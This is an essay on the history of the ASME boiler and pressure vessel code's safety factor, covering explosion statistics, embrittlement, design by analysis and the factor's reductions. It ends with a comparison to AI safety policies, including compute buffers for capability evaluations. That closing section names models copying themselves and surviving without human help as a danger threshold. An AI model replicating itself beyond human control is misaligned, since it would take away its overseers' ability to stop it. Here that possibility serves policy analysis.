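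ASME's boiler committee responded in 1925, before the laboratory work was finished, by recommending a minimum ratio of sodium sulphate to alkalinity, measured as sodium carbonate. The ratio was one to one at pressures up to 150 psi, two to one from 150 to 250, and three to one above that. The committee also called for a careful examination of any seam that kept leaking after calking. Straub calls the ratios a "rule of thumb" taken from plant experience. The original factor of five was also a rule of this kind. The ratios seem to have worked, since by 1930 Straub knew of no embrittlement in a boiler whose feed water met them.

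A lack of cracks meant much less in a plant that ignored the ratios. Straub looked for boilers that had run safely on the wrong kind of water and found one plant where they had done so for seven years. He couldn't explain why its boilers hadn't cracked, and six months later the plant found cracks in them.

Owners could also prevent the cracking by calking seams only on the inside, so that water that got in could leak out freely instead of concentrating. Seamless drums had no riveted joints, but they were too expensive for small, low-pressure boilers. Adding phosphate to the water could also prevent cracking, although calcium used it up first. One plant's adviser recommended a pound of phosphate a day when the calcium alone would have used up nine.

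Later engineers could test a plant's water directly. ASTM's *D 807* (1960) describes a detector that imitates a leaking boiler seam, with stress, leakage and concentrated water acting continuously. In a real seam, those conditions might occur together only some of the time, so the test was deliberately harsher than normal service. Modern engineers treat this kind of damage separately from bursting under pressure. *Equivalent Safety Evaluation of the 2021 Edition* (Lower, Oland and Rose, 2022) lists stress corrosion among a vessel's potential failure modes.

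After welding replaced rivets, chemical attack continued to cause failures in vessels with generous margins. The National Board's *Factors Affecting Inservice Cracking of Weld Zone in Corrosive Service* describes a gas-treatment vessel, designed to ASME rules, that went into operation in 1969. It was 8½ feet across, with one-inch plate, and ran at 200 psi, which gives a hoop stress of 10,200 psi. Its grade of steel has a minimum tensile strength of 70,000 psi, so the plate had a safety factor of almost seven. The vessel contained hydrogen sulphide. Blisters began to form in its lower plates soon after start-up, and it eventually ruptured.

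## Whether the Code reduced explosions

The Code didn't cover every way a boiler could fail, but it could still have prevented many explosions. Finding out whether it did requires knowing how many boilers exploded each year, how many were in use, and what else was changing at the time. American records are weak on all three.

### Hartford's yearly counts

The best early figures come from *The Locomotive*, the magazine of the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, which described explosions each month and totaled them at the end of the year. The 1880 row below comes from Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*, which printed Hartford's count in March 1881. The number of explosions for 1887 comes from Babcock & Wilcox, and the rest of the data comes from Hartford itself.

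| Year | Explosions | Killed | Injured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1880 | 170 | 259 | 555 |
| 1886 | not given | 254 | 314 |
| 1887 | 198 | 264 | 388 |
| 1888 | more than 180 | 331 | 505 |
| 1889 | 180 | 304 | 483 or 433 |

The last entry has two values because Hartford printed 483 injured, but subtracting the deaths from its combined total of 737 killed and injured leaves 433. The boiler maker Babcock & Wilcox reported 652 people killed or badly wounded in 1887, which is the sum of Hartford's 264 killed and 388 injured. Babcock & Wilcox almost certainly took its figure from Hartford, so the match is not independent confirmation.

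Hartford relied largely on newspapers, and it admitted that their reports were often vague about the dead and injured. It also heard of some explosions late or not at all. News of a threshing engine that blew up in Dakota on 31 October 1889 arrived too late for that month's list. In December a newspaper reported a boiler explosion at a coal mine near Alliance, Ohio, and mentioned that the mine's other boiler had exploded a week earlier, but the magazine's December list omits the earlier explosion. The true totals were therefore higher than the lists show, and most of the missing explosions were probably small and killed nobody.

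In 1888 and 1889, Hartford counted each boiler that exploded rather than each accident, so five boilers that exploded together at a planing mill in Chattanooga counted as five explosions. Its numbered accounts for 1889 stop at 170, but its total for the year is 180. A similar difference in counting might explain why ASME gives 159 explosions for 1880 and Hartford gives 170, but ASME doesn't cite a source for its figure.

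The number of explosions is a steadier measure of boiler safety than the number of deaths, which depended heavily on how many people were nearby. In 1889 one boiler explosion destroyed a hotel in Hartford and killed 23 people, and another on the Mississippi steamer Corona killed 36. Those two accidents caused almost a fifth of that year's deaths from boiler explosions.

### Claims of thousands

ASME's history also reports that more than 2,000 boilers exploded in the 1880s, the society's first decade. This figure is a little high but believable. Babcock & Wilcox wrote in 1889 that the yearly average over the previous ten years had been about the same as in 1880 and 1887, which gives roughly 1,840 for a decade. History Skills' *The dangers and disasters of early steam technology* gives "more than 1,200" for 1880 to 1890, citing unnamed "early safety reports". That is about 120 a year, well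 below every yearly count above.

Modern articles report much larger numbers. In 1999, ACHR News' *Maintaining boilers for safety* reported more than 21,000 boiler and pressure-vessel accidents in the United States since 1990, or around 2,300 a year. Compared with Hartford's lists, this would mean that boilers had become a far bigger danger after eighty years of the Code.

The figure almost certainly comes from the National Board, the inspectors' association founded in 1919, which recorded 2,612 "incidents" in North America in 1995 and 2,087 in 1996. According to its report *The Trend of Boiler/Pressure Vessel Incidents* (1997), an incident need not be a catastrophic failure and can be as minor as a heating boiler damaged by running low on water. In 1996 there was one injury for every 27 incidents, or about 77 injuries. In 1889 each explosion injured two or three people on average and killed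 between one and two. The modern incident totals therefore can't be compared with the old explosion totals.

### Explosions per boiler

Even a perfect count of explosions would be weak evidence of the Code's effect without the number of boilers in use. *Record of Industrial Accidents in the United States to 1925* (Chaney, 1927) illustrates the problem with six years of accidents in Pennsylvania. Metalworking had 343,163 accidents and coal mining had 300,524, but the difference may only reflect more people working longer hours in metalworking. Chaney also quotes the statistician Frederick Hoffman, who wrote in 1914 that no important American industry had complete and trustworthy accident statistics.

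For boilers, ASME's estimate of some 100,000 in service by 1890 allows one rough rate:

180 explosions ÷ 100,000 boilers = 1.8 explosions per 1,000 boilers a year

At that rate, a boiler that ran for twenty years had about a 3.5 percent chance of exploding, though the real figure could easily be half or double that. Hartford missed some explosions, which makes the rate too low. But its lists included locomotives, steamboats and farm engines, which makes the rate too high if ASME's figure of 100,000 left them out.

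The risk also varied by trade. Of the 170 boilers that exploded in 1880, 47 were in sawmills and other woodworking plants, and 15 were on steamboats, dredges and similar craft. Fitch wrote in 1916 that sawmill boilers still had considerably more accidents than boilers at street railways and power companies, and partly blamed poor care. If small sawmills closed and large power stations replaced them, the national explosion rate would fall without any change in the rules.

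### Why a fall would be hard to see

The totals above end 25 years before the Code came out, so they show how dangerous boilers were but not whether the Code reduced explosions. A fair comparison of the years before and after would also need to separate boilers built to the Code from older ones, because rules for new construction could make boilers safer only as fast as owners replaced them.

Suppose owners replaced 4 percent of boilers a year, every state adopted the Code at once, and a Code boiler was half as likely to explode as the one it replaced. All three assumptions are invented, and the second is much too generous. After five years, a fifth of the boilers would be Code boilers, and explosions would fall by a tenth, from 180 a year to 162. Chance alone would typically move a yearly count of 180 up or down by about 13. If the number of boilers also grew by 2 percent a year, the total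 would barely fall.

The rules for boilers already in use could reduce explosions faster than the factor of five for new boilers, since an inspector could lower a boiler's pressure the same day. If explosions fell sharply within two or three years of a state adopting the Code, inspection would therefore be the likelier cause.

Massachusetts seems to offer a better test, because it had rules from 1908 and most states had none. The rules didn't end explosions there. On 29 December 1910, a boiler at an ice company near Pittsfield exploded and killed 17 people, according to newspaper reports collected in US Deadly Events' *Boiler explosion, Morewood Lake Ice Company, south of Pittsfield, MA*. But one accident can't show whether the state's rate had gone up or down. The Locomotive named the places where boilers exploded, so explosions could be counted by state, but calculating rates would also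 require the number of boilers in each state.

Comparing Massachusetts with other states would have two further problems. Makers who built boilers to the Massachusetts rules could also sell them elsewhere, which would make other states safer and hide part of the rules' benefit. The state also treated second-hand lap-seam boilers harshly, which gave owners a reason to sell them in other states. Explosions of the state's worst boilers would then count against other states, which would make Massachusetts look safer by comparison.

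### Insured and uninsured boilers

Hartford's inspectors condemned 426 boilers in 1888 and 478 in 1889. If even a tenth of those condemned in 1889 would otherwise have exploded that year, the national total of explosions would have been about a quarter higher. The tenth is a guess, but the example shows that inspection could have prevented many explosions long before the Code.

Comparing the accident rates of insured and uninsured boilers wouldn't show whether inspection prevented explosions. Insurers could refuse bad boilers, and owners who paid for inspection were probably more careful already, so insured boilers should have had a better record even if the inspectors achieved nothing. Insurance alone didn't make a boiler safe, since Hartford had insured the boiler that exploded at Brockton.

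Fitch wrote that inspection lowered insurers' losses relative to their premiums. Hartford's founders charged 1 to 1½ percent of the insured sum each year. By 1913 the average was below 1 percent, and some customers paid less than half of one percent. Falling risk could explain the drop, but so could competition, since Hartford's first American rival appeared in 1883. Policies had also grown to cover much larger sums, which can lower the premium per dollar insured because inspecting a boiler costs the same whatever the size of the policy.

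The share of defects that Hartford's inspectors called dangerous rose from 9.6 percent in 1906 to 12.3 percent in 1915, so the defect counts give no evidence that boilers were in better condition just before the Code. Either worse boilers or stricter inspectors could explain the rise.

### Other changes that made boilers safer

Better steel probably caused some of the drop in explosions that people credit to the Code. Hartford was already asking for ductile plate in the 1890s, and any boiler maker who followed its specification got much of the benefit without a law. The Code contributed by requiring the remaining makers to do the same.

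Boilers were also getting larger and fewer. Fitch says a plant that once needed two boilers of 200 horsepower, or three of 125, might now install one of 400 to 500. Replacing three boilers with one would cut a plant's expected explosions by two-thirds if each boiler's risk stayed the same. Fitch suspected that the single large boiler was more hazardous, and it could certainly do more damage.

Many of the large boilers were water-tube boilers, which their makers advertised as nearly free of destructive explosions. Fitch mentions seven that exploded together at a St. Louis traction company in 1903, so the design was not immune. Still, Thurston's argument that a break in one tube should stay local is a good reason to expect fewer disasters.

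A factory that ran electric motors on power from a central station no longer needed a boiler to drive an engine. In 1916 Fitch thought electricity would become important but had not yet seriously affected boiler insurance. Electrification is therefore a poor explanation for any improvement before the First World War, but a much better one for improvement in the decades after it. Many factories still kept some boilers because they needed steam for heating and for processes such as dyeing.

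Fitch also predicted in 1916 that industrial accidents of every kind would fall over the next decade, because new compensation laws made employers pay for injuries. If he was right, boiler casualties would have dropped even without a boiler code. Another possible explanation is feed water treatment, which stopped a kind of cracking that the first Code did not address. Welding later eliminated riveted seams, but it is harder to count as a rival explanation because ASME's own rules governed how shops could weld a boiler.

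Locomotives provide some evidence that regulation could reduce explosions without insurance. Railroads had kept their boilers out of the ASME rules, and most carried no boiler insurance. A few years before Fitch wrote, the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railroad regulator, began regulating how locomotive boilers were designed, built and inspected. He reports a noticeable drop in explosions over the following "year or two", but that is a short period and he gives no figures. Even if the drop was real, it doesn't show whether the design rules or the inspections caused it.

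### Britain

Britain had fewer boiler casualties than the United States, according to the statistics available to Fitch. He attributed the difference to an American habit of hurry and to much faster industrial growth in the United States. The growth explanation is plausible, because faster growth means more new plants and inexperienced firemen, but differences in British institutions may also have contributed.

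The Manchester Steam Users' Association began inspecting its members' boilers in 1855, eleven years before Hartford opened. It didn't pay for losses, but in 1859 the company that became Vulcan was the first to combine inspection with an insurance policy. Under the Boiler Explosions Acts of 1882 and 1890, owners had to report an explosion to the Board of Trade, even if nobody had died. The Board could investigate the cause, including any skipped repairs, and hold a public hearing. Hansard (1907) records the Board presenting a report to Parliament on the working of the Acts.

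The Board counted 77 explosions in Great Britain in the year to June 1907, or about two per million people, compared with about three per million in the United States in 1889. The years differ, and population is a poor substitute for the number of boilers. But British owners had to report explosions by law, while Hartford relied on newspaper clippings, so the British count probably missed fewer and the real gap may have been wider.

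The contrast between Britain and the United States was greater on the railways. Railway Wonders of the World's *A Safety Locomotive Boiler*, a popular British account, described locomotive explosions as very rare in Britain and put them at about one a week in the United States. The United States had many more locomotives, which explains some of the difference, and the writer's plain pride in British engineering may have biased the comparison.

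Britain achieved its safety record without a single compulsory construction code for factory boilers, and the Manchester association accepted a safety factor of four. This suggests that inspection and inquiries could achieve much of the reduction in explosions that Americans later credited to the Code, though it doesn't show that a factor of four was as safe as five.

### The steamboat laws and the Sultana

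The United States had already tried regulating steamboat boilers. A federal law of 1838 required owners to have them inspected every six months, but it gave inspectors no technical standard to apply. The Steamboat Act of 1852 set one for passenger steamers. It required stamped iron plate, a yearly hydrostatic test at one and a half times the working pressure, and licensed engineers. It also limited pressure to 110 psi for a boiler 42 inches across with quarter-inch plate, and inspectors adjusted the limit for other sizes.

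This limit contained a safety margin, although the law didn't state one. The hoop stress in the standard boiler was 110 × 42 ÷ 0.5, or 9,240 psi. If the iron broke at 50,000 psi and a single-riveted seam kept 56 percent of the plate's strength, the safety factor was about three.

People continued to die in steamboat accidents. In 1860 one of the principal inspectors told Scientific American that there had been 184 deaths from all causes, excluding 300 on the Lady Elgin, which sank after a collision. The magazine added 13 from the propeller steamer Globe, whose boiler had just exploded at Chicago. The stated cause was water pumped into an overheated boiler, but the Franklin Institute's experiments in the 1830s had produced evidence against that explanation.

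On 27 April 1865, three of the four boilers on the steamboat Sultana exploded on the Mississippi, seven miles north of Memphis. The boat was carrying about 2,200 people, though its legal capacity was 376. More than 1,500 died, most of them Union soldiers on their way home from Confederate prisons.

By most accounts, a boilermaker at Vicksburg had patched a leaking bulge in one boiler a few days earlier. The patch was a quarter of an inch thick, while the original plate was a little over a third of an inch. For a quarter-inch plate on a boiler 46 inches across, the 1852 rule allowed about 100 psi (110 × 42 ÷ 46). The boat's certificate, issued before the repair, allowed 145 psi, and the engineers apparently kept running close to that pressure even though the thinner patch had reduced the margin the law was meant to provide.

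The thin patch alone may not have burst the boiler. At 145 psi the hoop stress in it would be about 13,300 psi, which on the same assumptions leaves a safety factor of about two at the seam. Something else, such as low water or brittle iron, probably contributed, but according to ASME's history, nobody determined the cause. The disaster was so large because the boat was carrying about six times its legal load.

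A certified pressure limit therefore works only if people follow it after the inspector leaves. The steamboat law included a safety margin, a rule on materials and a pressure test, but none of these stopped an owner in a hurry from making a cheap repair and overloading the boat. The federal rule on the tin in fusible plugs had the same weakness decades later.

In 1871 Congress extended the law to nearly all steam vessels and put the inspectors under a single national head. Stronger administration didn't end explosions, and the Corona exploded in 1889. Boilers on land had much less supervision. Scientific American's *Boiler Explosions* (1869) described state supervision of them as so inefficient "as almost to amount to nothing". Any benefit of the steamboat laws would be hard to see in national explosion totals, because most boilers were on land.

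### How much credit the Code deserves

The clearest evidence that the Code prevented explosions concerns lap joints. The Code banned lengthwise lap joints in large power boilers, so a boiler built to its rules couldn't explode from a crack in one, as the Brockton boiler did. Hartford had found similar cracks in several other boilers before they burst, so the ban very likely prevented some explosions. Nobody can say how many, because the causes of the explosions on the old lists were seldom established.

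The National Board's figures for 1992 to 1996 fit this account. The leading causes of incidents in those years were low water, operator error and poor maintenance, which a thicker shell would do little to prevent. This is roughly the pattern we would expect if the construction rules had worked and operating problems remained. But low water is also common in small heating boilers, which inspectors see most often, so the figures are only weak support.

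The Code, inspection and insurance together probably made American boilers less likely to explode. The Code probably contributed something of its own, because it reached makers and owners whom Hartford could not. The size of that contribution is unknown, and the available counts are compatible with anything from a modest effect to a large one. There is almost no statistical evidence for the effect of using a factor of five rather than four or six.

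## How the safety factor shrank as knowledge grew

ASME's committees lowered the factor several times, even though accident records gave them little guidance on how a lower factor would perform. By then the Code had grown into several sections, including Section I for power boilers and Section VIII for pressure vessels with no fire under them, such as compressed-air tanks. The committees lowered the factor in the ordinary rules of both from five to four around the middle of the twentieth century, and to 3.5 in 1999. Since the 1960s, stricter alternative rules have allowed a factor of three or less.

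### What a smaller factor changes

Lowering the safety factor from 5 to 3.5 raises the allowed stress by 43 percent (5 ÷ 3.5 = 1.43). At the same pressure, the plate can be 30 percent thinner (3.5 ÷ 5 = 0.70). The shortest crack that would suddenly break a flat plate is about half as long, because its length varies with the square of the factor (0.70² = 0.49).

The next table applies this to steel with a tensile strength of 55,000 psi. The crack figures use the earlier assumptions about toughness and crack growth.

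| Safety factor | Allowed stress (psi) | Plate needed, compared with factor 5 | Critical crack, flat plate (cm) | Crack growth per load cycle, compared with factor 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11,000 | 100% | 28 | 1 |
| 4 | 13,750 | 80% | 18 | 2.0 |
| 3.5 | 15,714 | 70% | 14 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 18,333 | 60% | 10 | 4.6 |

Lowering the safety factor from five to 3.5 shrinks the critical crack in the example boiler from about 15 cm to about 9 cm, after correcting for bulging. In a flat plate, the steel would need 43 percent more toughness to tolerate the same crack as at a factor of five. The margin against permanent stretching also falls, from 2.5 to 1.75.

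Welding also saved steel. The boiler in the worked example needed half-inch plate at a factor of five because its riveted seam had only 80 percent of the plate's strength. A welded seam as strong as the plate would reduce the thickness to 0.4 inches, and lowering the factor to 3.5 would reduce it further to 0.28 inches. The better seam therefore accounts for nearly half the saving.

### From five to four

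ORNL (2017), a study by Oak Ridge National Laboratory, reprints a history of the safety factor by Martin Bernstein and Lloyd Yoder, who wrote a guide to Section I. They say ASME lowered the factor from five to four during the Second World War to save steel. But the Welding Research Council's *Evaluation of Design Margins for Section VIII, Div. 1 and 2* (1998) dates the factor of four to the 1950s.

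Both dates make sense if the wartime change was temporary. In *1949 Code Allowables*, on an engineers' forum, jharris3 gives the allowed stress for one common steel as 13,750 psi in 1943, 11,000 in 1949 and 13,750 again in 1952. These are exactly a quarter, a fifth and a quarter of 55,000 psi. In *1946 ASME Sect 8*, MIMFFS dates the wartime change to 1944, says the 1946 edition went back to a factor of five, and dates the permanent change to 1951.

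Other details are less certain. A contributor to a thread by DK44, *ASME SEC VIII Div 1 & 2 Allowable stress criteria history*, says the wartime reduction came through Case 979. (A Code case is a ruling that ASME can issue without waiting for a new edition.) MIMFFS instead cites Case 986 of 1942, and reports that ASME has no copies of cases from before the early 1970s. Another contributor to the thread says the printed 1943 edition still used a factor of five. That contributor traces the factor of four to a separate code that ASME and the American Petroleum Institute published in 1934 and that ASME merged with its own in the early 1950s.

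Forum posts are weak evidence, but most of them fit a temporary reduction followed by a permanent one around 1950. If the factor did go back to five after the war, the steel shortage explains the first cut better than new knowledge does. The permanent cut is harder to explain. By then ASME had some experience of vessels built with a factor of four, but the merger of the two codes could have led to the cut by itself.

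According to DK44's thread, Case 979 allowed the lower factor only if the vessel met additional requirements. The case also drew on experience with some boilers in the 1930s, which could use a factor of four if inspectors examined them every year.

The rules had also begun to deal with corrosion separately from the safety factor. ASME's *Rules for Construction of Unfired Pressure Vessels* (1944), the 1943 edition of Section VIII, called for a uniform extra thickness on parts that would corrode. It recommended frequent inspections until the owner knew how fast the metal was wearing away. If a designer added an eighth of an inch, the vessel could lose that much to corrosion and still have a safety factor of five.

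### A factor that reflected lack of knowledge

After the factor of four became permanent, ASME formed a special committee to find out whether the Code could allow still higher stresses without making vessels less safe. ASME (1969) explained the committee's reasoning in its published criteria.

The ordinary rules required a wall thick enough to keep the basic hoop stress below a limit in a table. Engineers knew that stresses were higher at corners and openings, but the rules didn't require anyone to calculate them. The safety factor and experience-based rules for particular details had to cover them. The rules gave even less guidance on stress from uneven heating. Section VIII told designers to consider temperature differences but didn't explain how.

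The committee concluded that if designers calculated these local stresses, the Code could use smaller, more rational margins instead of "a larger factor which really reflected lack of knowledge."

Designers were just getting the tools to do this. According to Jones (1989), an engineer who addressed the National Board, the finite element method became useful to them in the early 1960s. The method divides a vessel into many small pieces and calculates how each one stretches and pulls on its neighbours. ASME's code for nuclear vessels, Section III, appeared at about the same time. In 1968 ASME published similar rules for other vessels as Division 2 of Section VIII, and the existing rules became Division 1.

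Both sets of new rules lowered the factor on tensile strength from four to three. They also let the basic stress reach two-thirds of the yield point, up from five-eighths for steel. ASME considered the increase in allowable stress "quite safe" because the required analysis removed the need for a large factor to cover uncalculated stresses.

Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give a safety factor of three for nuclear vessels and five for heating boilers. According to the notes, heating boilers need a larger factor because the Code requires fewer quality checks on them.

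### One vessel head, designed two ways

The end of a pressure vessel is often a shallow dome that curves sharply at its rim to meet the cylinder. Engineers call this curve the knuckle. If the dome and the cylinder were separate, pressure would move them by different amounts, so the knuckle that joins them has to bend.

In design by rule, the Code's ordinary method, an engineer looks up the allowed stress, calculates the thickness, and makes the knuckle at least as rounded as the Code requires. The engineer never learns the stress in the knuckle, but relies on the experience behind the minimum radius. The 1914 ban on large lap joints was the same kind of rule.

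In design by analysis, the engineer calculates the stresses in the knuckle and sorts them into three groups:

- Primary stress balances the pressure. Stretching doesn't relieve it, so if it is too high across the whole wall, the metal keeps stretching until it hardens enough to stop or the vessel bursts.
- Secondary stress comes from parts that restrain each other, as the dome and cylinder do. A little permanent stretching relieves it.
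- Peak stress occurs at a small spot such as a notch. It hardly changes the vessel's shape, but it can start a fatigue crack.

For a steel with a tensile strength of 55,000 psi and a yield point of 27,500 psi, one-third of the tensile strength and two-thirds of the yield point both equal 18,333 psi. This is the basic limit, and the other limits are derived from it.

| Stress | Limit | For this steel (psi) |
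|---|---|---|
| Average through the wall, away from details | Basic limit | 18,333 |
| Average through the wall in a small region, such as a knuckle | 1.5 times the basic limit | 27,500 |
| Primary and secondary stress together | 3 times the basic limit | 55,000 |
| Peak stress included | Fatigue curve | Depends on the number of load cycles |

Suppose the calculated stress averages 24,000 psi through the knuckle and reaches 45,000 psi at its surface, where bending adds to the average (both figures are invented). This design would fail a single limit of 18,333 psi, but it passes under the 1969 criteria if it also meets the fatigue limit.

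A calculated stress of 45,000 psi is acceptable in steel that yields at 27,500 psi because the steel yields only once. The calculation assumes that it never yields, but the surface stretches permanently the first time the pressure rises. When the pressure drops, the surrounding metal squeezes the stretched spot and leaves it with a compression of 17,500 psi. The next rise in pressure has to remove that compression first, so the stress only climbs back to 27,500 psi and the spot doesn't yield again. This works for calculated stresses up to twice the yield point, which gives the limit of 55,000 psi.

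Design by analysis still required judgement, because it wasn't always obvious which group a stress belonged to. ASME printed a table that assigned most stresses to a group, so that designers would use the committee's judgement instead of their own. The committee also had trouble with wide, thin heads, where the high stresses in the knuckle spread too far to count as local. It used a separate analysis to draw a chart for Division 2 that designers of these heads could follow.

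### Measuring a margin against fatigue

The fatigue limits had their own safety factor. ASME started with tests in which small polished pieces of steel cracked after a known number of cycles. It then divided the stress by two or the number of cycles by twenty, whichever gave the stricter result. ASME warned that a vessel would not last twenty times its specified life, because the factor had to cover differences in size and surroundings as well as scatter in the tests.

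The Pressure Vessel Research Committee, a private group funded by vessel makers and users, checked these factors by repeatedly raising and lowering the pressure in 12-inch models and full-size vessels three feet across. The researchers detected no new cracks at stresses below the limit, and no crack went through a wall in fewer than three times the allowed number of cycles.

The tests were much better evidence than the 1914 committee had for its factor of five, because they showed roughly how much of the margin real vessels used up, not only that most vessels held. But they couldn't show how a vessel would hold up in a corrosive chemical.

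### Eight ways to fail

The 1914 pressure formula accounted for only one kind of failure, bursting. The 1969 criteria list eight ways a vessel can fail, but stress limits deal with only some of them.

| Way of failing | How the criteria deal with it |
|---|---|
| Too much springy movement, or buckling | Special limits, with attention to shape and stiffness |
| Too much permanent stretching | Limits on primary stress |
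| Brittle fracture | Choice of steel |
| Slow stretching or rupture at high temperature (creep) | Not yet covered, so the rules exclude such temperatures |
| Distortion that grows with each load cycle | Limits on primary and secondary stress together |
| Fatigue after relatively few large load cycles | Limits on peak stress |
| Stress corrosion | Left to the designer |
| Corrosion and fatigue together | Left to the designer |

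Brittle fracture is the most important gap in the argument for a smaller factor. Lowering the factor from four to three cut the critical crack size in a flat plate by 44 percent, and the new stress analysis did nothing to offset that. Protection against brittle fracture had to come from tougher steel and from inspectors who found cracks while they were small.

Later editions asked for more toughness in some vessels. The usual check is the Charpy test, in which a swinging hammer breaks a notched bar. The tougher the steel, the more it spreads sideways before it breaks. Lower and colleagues found that for many steels, Division 2 required about 30 percent more sideways spread in 2021 than in 2007. Section I still had no toughness requirement in 2021, because boilers run hot enough that brittle fracture is very unlikely.

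### From four to 3.5

By the 1990s, the Code's factor of about four on tensile strength was putting its users at a disadvantage in world markets. Bernstein and Yoder write that most other countries didn't apply that factor. Foreign designs could base their stress limits on yield strength alone, which often allowed higher stresses and thinner plate. ASME's committees began to reconsider the factor in response.

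In 1996 they asked the Pressure Vessel Research Council, as the research group was by then called, whether a lower factor would be safe. The council reviewed the improvements since the early 1940s and recommended the change. In mid-1998 ASME approved three Code cases that allowed a factor of 3.5 for a limited group of materials. Case 2284 covered Section I and the other two covered Section VIII. Some states were reluctant to accept the cases or had no quick way to do so. According to the Welding Research Council, the new factor became part of Division 1 itself on 1 July 1999.

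*Adjusting the Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code* (2000), a Hendrix Group Reporter newsletter summary of ASME's own article on the change, says the 1999 revisions also covered Section I. The revisions did not change the limits for yielding and creep. The newsletter attributes the lower factor to half a century of progress in steelmaking, fracture toughness, welding and methods such as X-ray that inspect a vessel without cutting it open. Bernstein and Yoder add that ASME had required makers to have a quality control system since 1973. Makers had therefore met most of the conditions for the lower factor long before ASME allowed it.

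Lowering the safety factor from 4 to 3.5 allows up to 14 percent more stress, but Bernstein and Yoder expected few materials to gain that much, because the yield limit would cap the increase. For example, the allowable stress for steel with a tensile strength of 55,000 psi and a yield point of 22,000 psi would rise by only 7 percent, from 13,750 psi to 14,667 psi.

Competition explains the timing of the change to 3.5 better than knowledge does, because the improvements had built up over fifty years and nobody credits the change to a particular discovery in the 1990s. But without those improvements, ASME would have had a much weaker case for 3.5. The factor of three also had an economic motive. The special committee's original job was to look for ways to allow higher stresses, and the new methods of analysis gave it one.

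Comparing safety factors between countries can be misleading. Contributors to DK44's thread say European codes typically use about 2.4, but they disagree about whether those codes also require more inspection than ASME's. If the European codes do, a European vessel has a smaller margin partly because its maker knows more about it.

The alternative rules in Division 2 allowed still lower factors. The Welding Research Council's bulletin led to proposals for several levels of margin, from 3.0 down to 1.8, each with changes to design and construction. According to DK44's thread, Division 2 adopted 2.4 in 2007 and split into two classes in 2017, with factors of 3.0 and 2.4. Lower and colleagues confirm that the 2021 edition has two classes. A factor of 2.4 would not raise the allowable stress for the steel in the knuckle example, because the yield limit would still cap it at 18,333 psi. Only steel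 with a yield point above half its tensile strength can benefit from the lower factor.

### Evidence that safety did not suffer

The two reports in the Welding Research Council's bulletin considered burst tests, records of failures, fatigue, fracture and foreign codes. This is the right kind of evidence, since experience abroad can show how vessels with smaller margins perform in service. But the Pressure Vessel Research Council sponsored the bulletin, and the makers and users who had traditionally funded that council stood to save money on steel. Users also had a reason to be careful, because they would have to operate the vessels.

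ORNL's study compared the 1992 and 2015 editions, from before and after the change to 3.5, and concluded that they were equivalent in safety. It compared the rules on materials, design, welding, inspection and testing, not the failure rates of vessels built under them. The study also addressed a practical problem for liquefied natural gas plants, which federal rules still required to use the 1992 edition even though makers could no longer get ASME's stamp for a new vessel built to it. A finding of equivalence gave plant owners grounds for using vessels built to the 2015 edition instead.

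The 2022 study by Lower and colleagues also found equivalent safety, but it compared the 2007 and 2021 editions. Both came after the safety factor fell from four to 3.5, so the study can't show whether the lower factor was as safe. Lower's *Safety Equivalency Evaluation of 1992 and 2023 Editions* again used an edition from before the change as its baseline.

These evaluators were well qualified but not very independent of ASME. Lower is vice-chair of its boiler and pressure vessel standards committee, and the two engineers who reviewed the 2017 study had written ASME's commentary on Division 2. Their conclusion may well be right, but it is mostly a judgement about rules they helped write or explain.

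Bernstein and Yoder also point to the good safety record of equipment built to the Code. They mention that new data sometimes led ASME to lower the allowed stress at high temperatures significantly, so its committees revised the limits in both directions. Accident totals are less useful evidence, because a small rise in failures from thinner plate would be hard to see among the many incidents with other causes.

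### Old vessels keep their old limits

Lowering the factor for new vessels raised the question of whether the lower factor should also apply to existing ones. Suppose a vessel was built with half-inch plate, the minimum at a factor of four, and corrosion has removed a sixteenth of an inch. At a factor of 3.5 the minimum is seven-sixteenths of an inch, so the thinned wall would pass without a repair.

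The Indiana Boiler and Pressure Vessel Rules Board's *Permitted Stress Values for Boiler and Pressure Vessel Calculations* records a unanimous decision on 7 March 2007 that an owner can't use a higher stress than the Code allowed when the vessel was built. The board was worried that many owners would use the Code's new, higher values to justify thinned walls or higher pressures and temperatures. It put the increase in allowed stress at about 12.5 percent, but that is the cut in the safety factor. The maximum increase in stress is 14 percent.

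The decision also makes technical sense. ASME justified the factor of 3.5 by citing better steel, welding and inspection, and a vessel from 1960 was built before those improvements.

An owner can still use an examination to argue for keeping an old vessel in service. ASME and the American Petroleum Institute publish a standard for calculating whether a vessel with a known flaw or thinned wall is safe to keep using. The standard allows some cracked vessels to keep running after an engineer measures the damage, whereas the 1914 Code banned boilers with cracked lengthwise seams.

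## Margins and inspection rules that already exist for AI

AI developers and some governments already have rules that resemble parts of the Code, including test schedules, outside inspection and limits on size. Unlike the Code, none of the rules now in force sets a true ratio of failure level to permitted level. Two companies came close in 2023 and 2024 with safety buffers of six, but both have since dropped the number.

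Most of these rules concern large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A developer trains a model by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, and the amount of arithmetic this takes is called training compute. More compute has generally produced more capable models, but nobody can calculate from compute alone what a model will be able to do. Developers therefore run capability evaluations, which test whether a model could cause serious harm, for example by helping someone make a weapon. If the model reaches a capability threshold, the developer's policy or the law requires stronger safeguards.

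### Two safety buffers of six

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was the first company to publish a policy of this kind, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar policies.

In version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) promised to pause training if a model came close to a danger level before the matching safeguards were ready. The next level covered models that would substantially raise the risk of misuse causing a catastrophe, meaning thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It also covered models that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and survive without human help. Anthropic set the limit for that ability at a 50 percent success rate on a list of tasks.

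Anthropic worried that a model could cross the threshold between one test and the next, because thorough tests take time. It designed its tests to trigger before the threshold, aiming for a sixfold gap in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better methods. If a developer uses three times as much compute and its methods become three times as efficient, effective compute rises ninefold.

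Suppose a model would become dangerous at 60 units of effective compute. With a buffer of six, the tests trigger at 10. Anthropic planned to test again after every fourfold increase, so a model that just missed the trigger at 10 would be tested again at about 40. The margin left at that point is:

60 ÷ 40 = 1.5

Training could continue within that remaining margin during the tests. Anthropic also planned to test every three months, because fine-tuning (further training for particular uses) and better tools can make a model more capable without much more compute.

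Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, published in May 2024, uses the same buffer but sets a longer interval between tests.

| Policy | Buffer | Effective compute grows before next test | Smallest margin left at next test |
|---|---|---|---|
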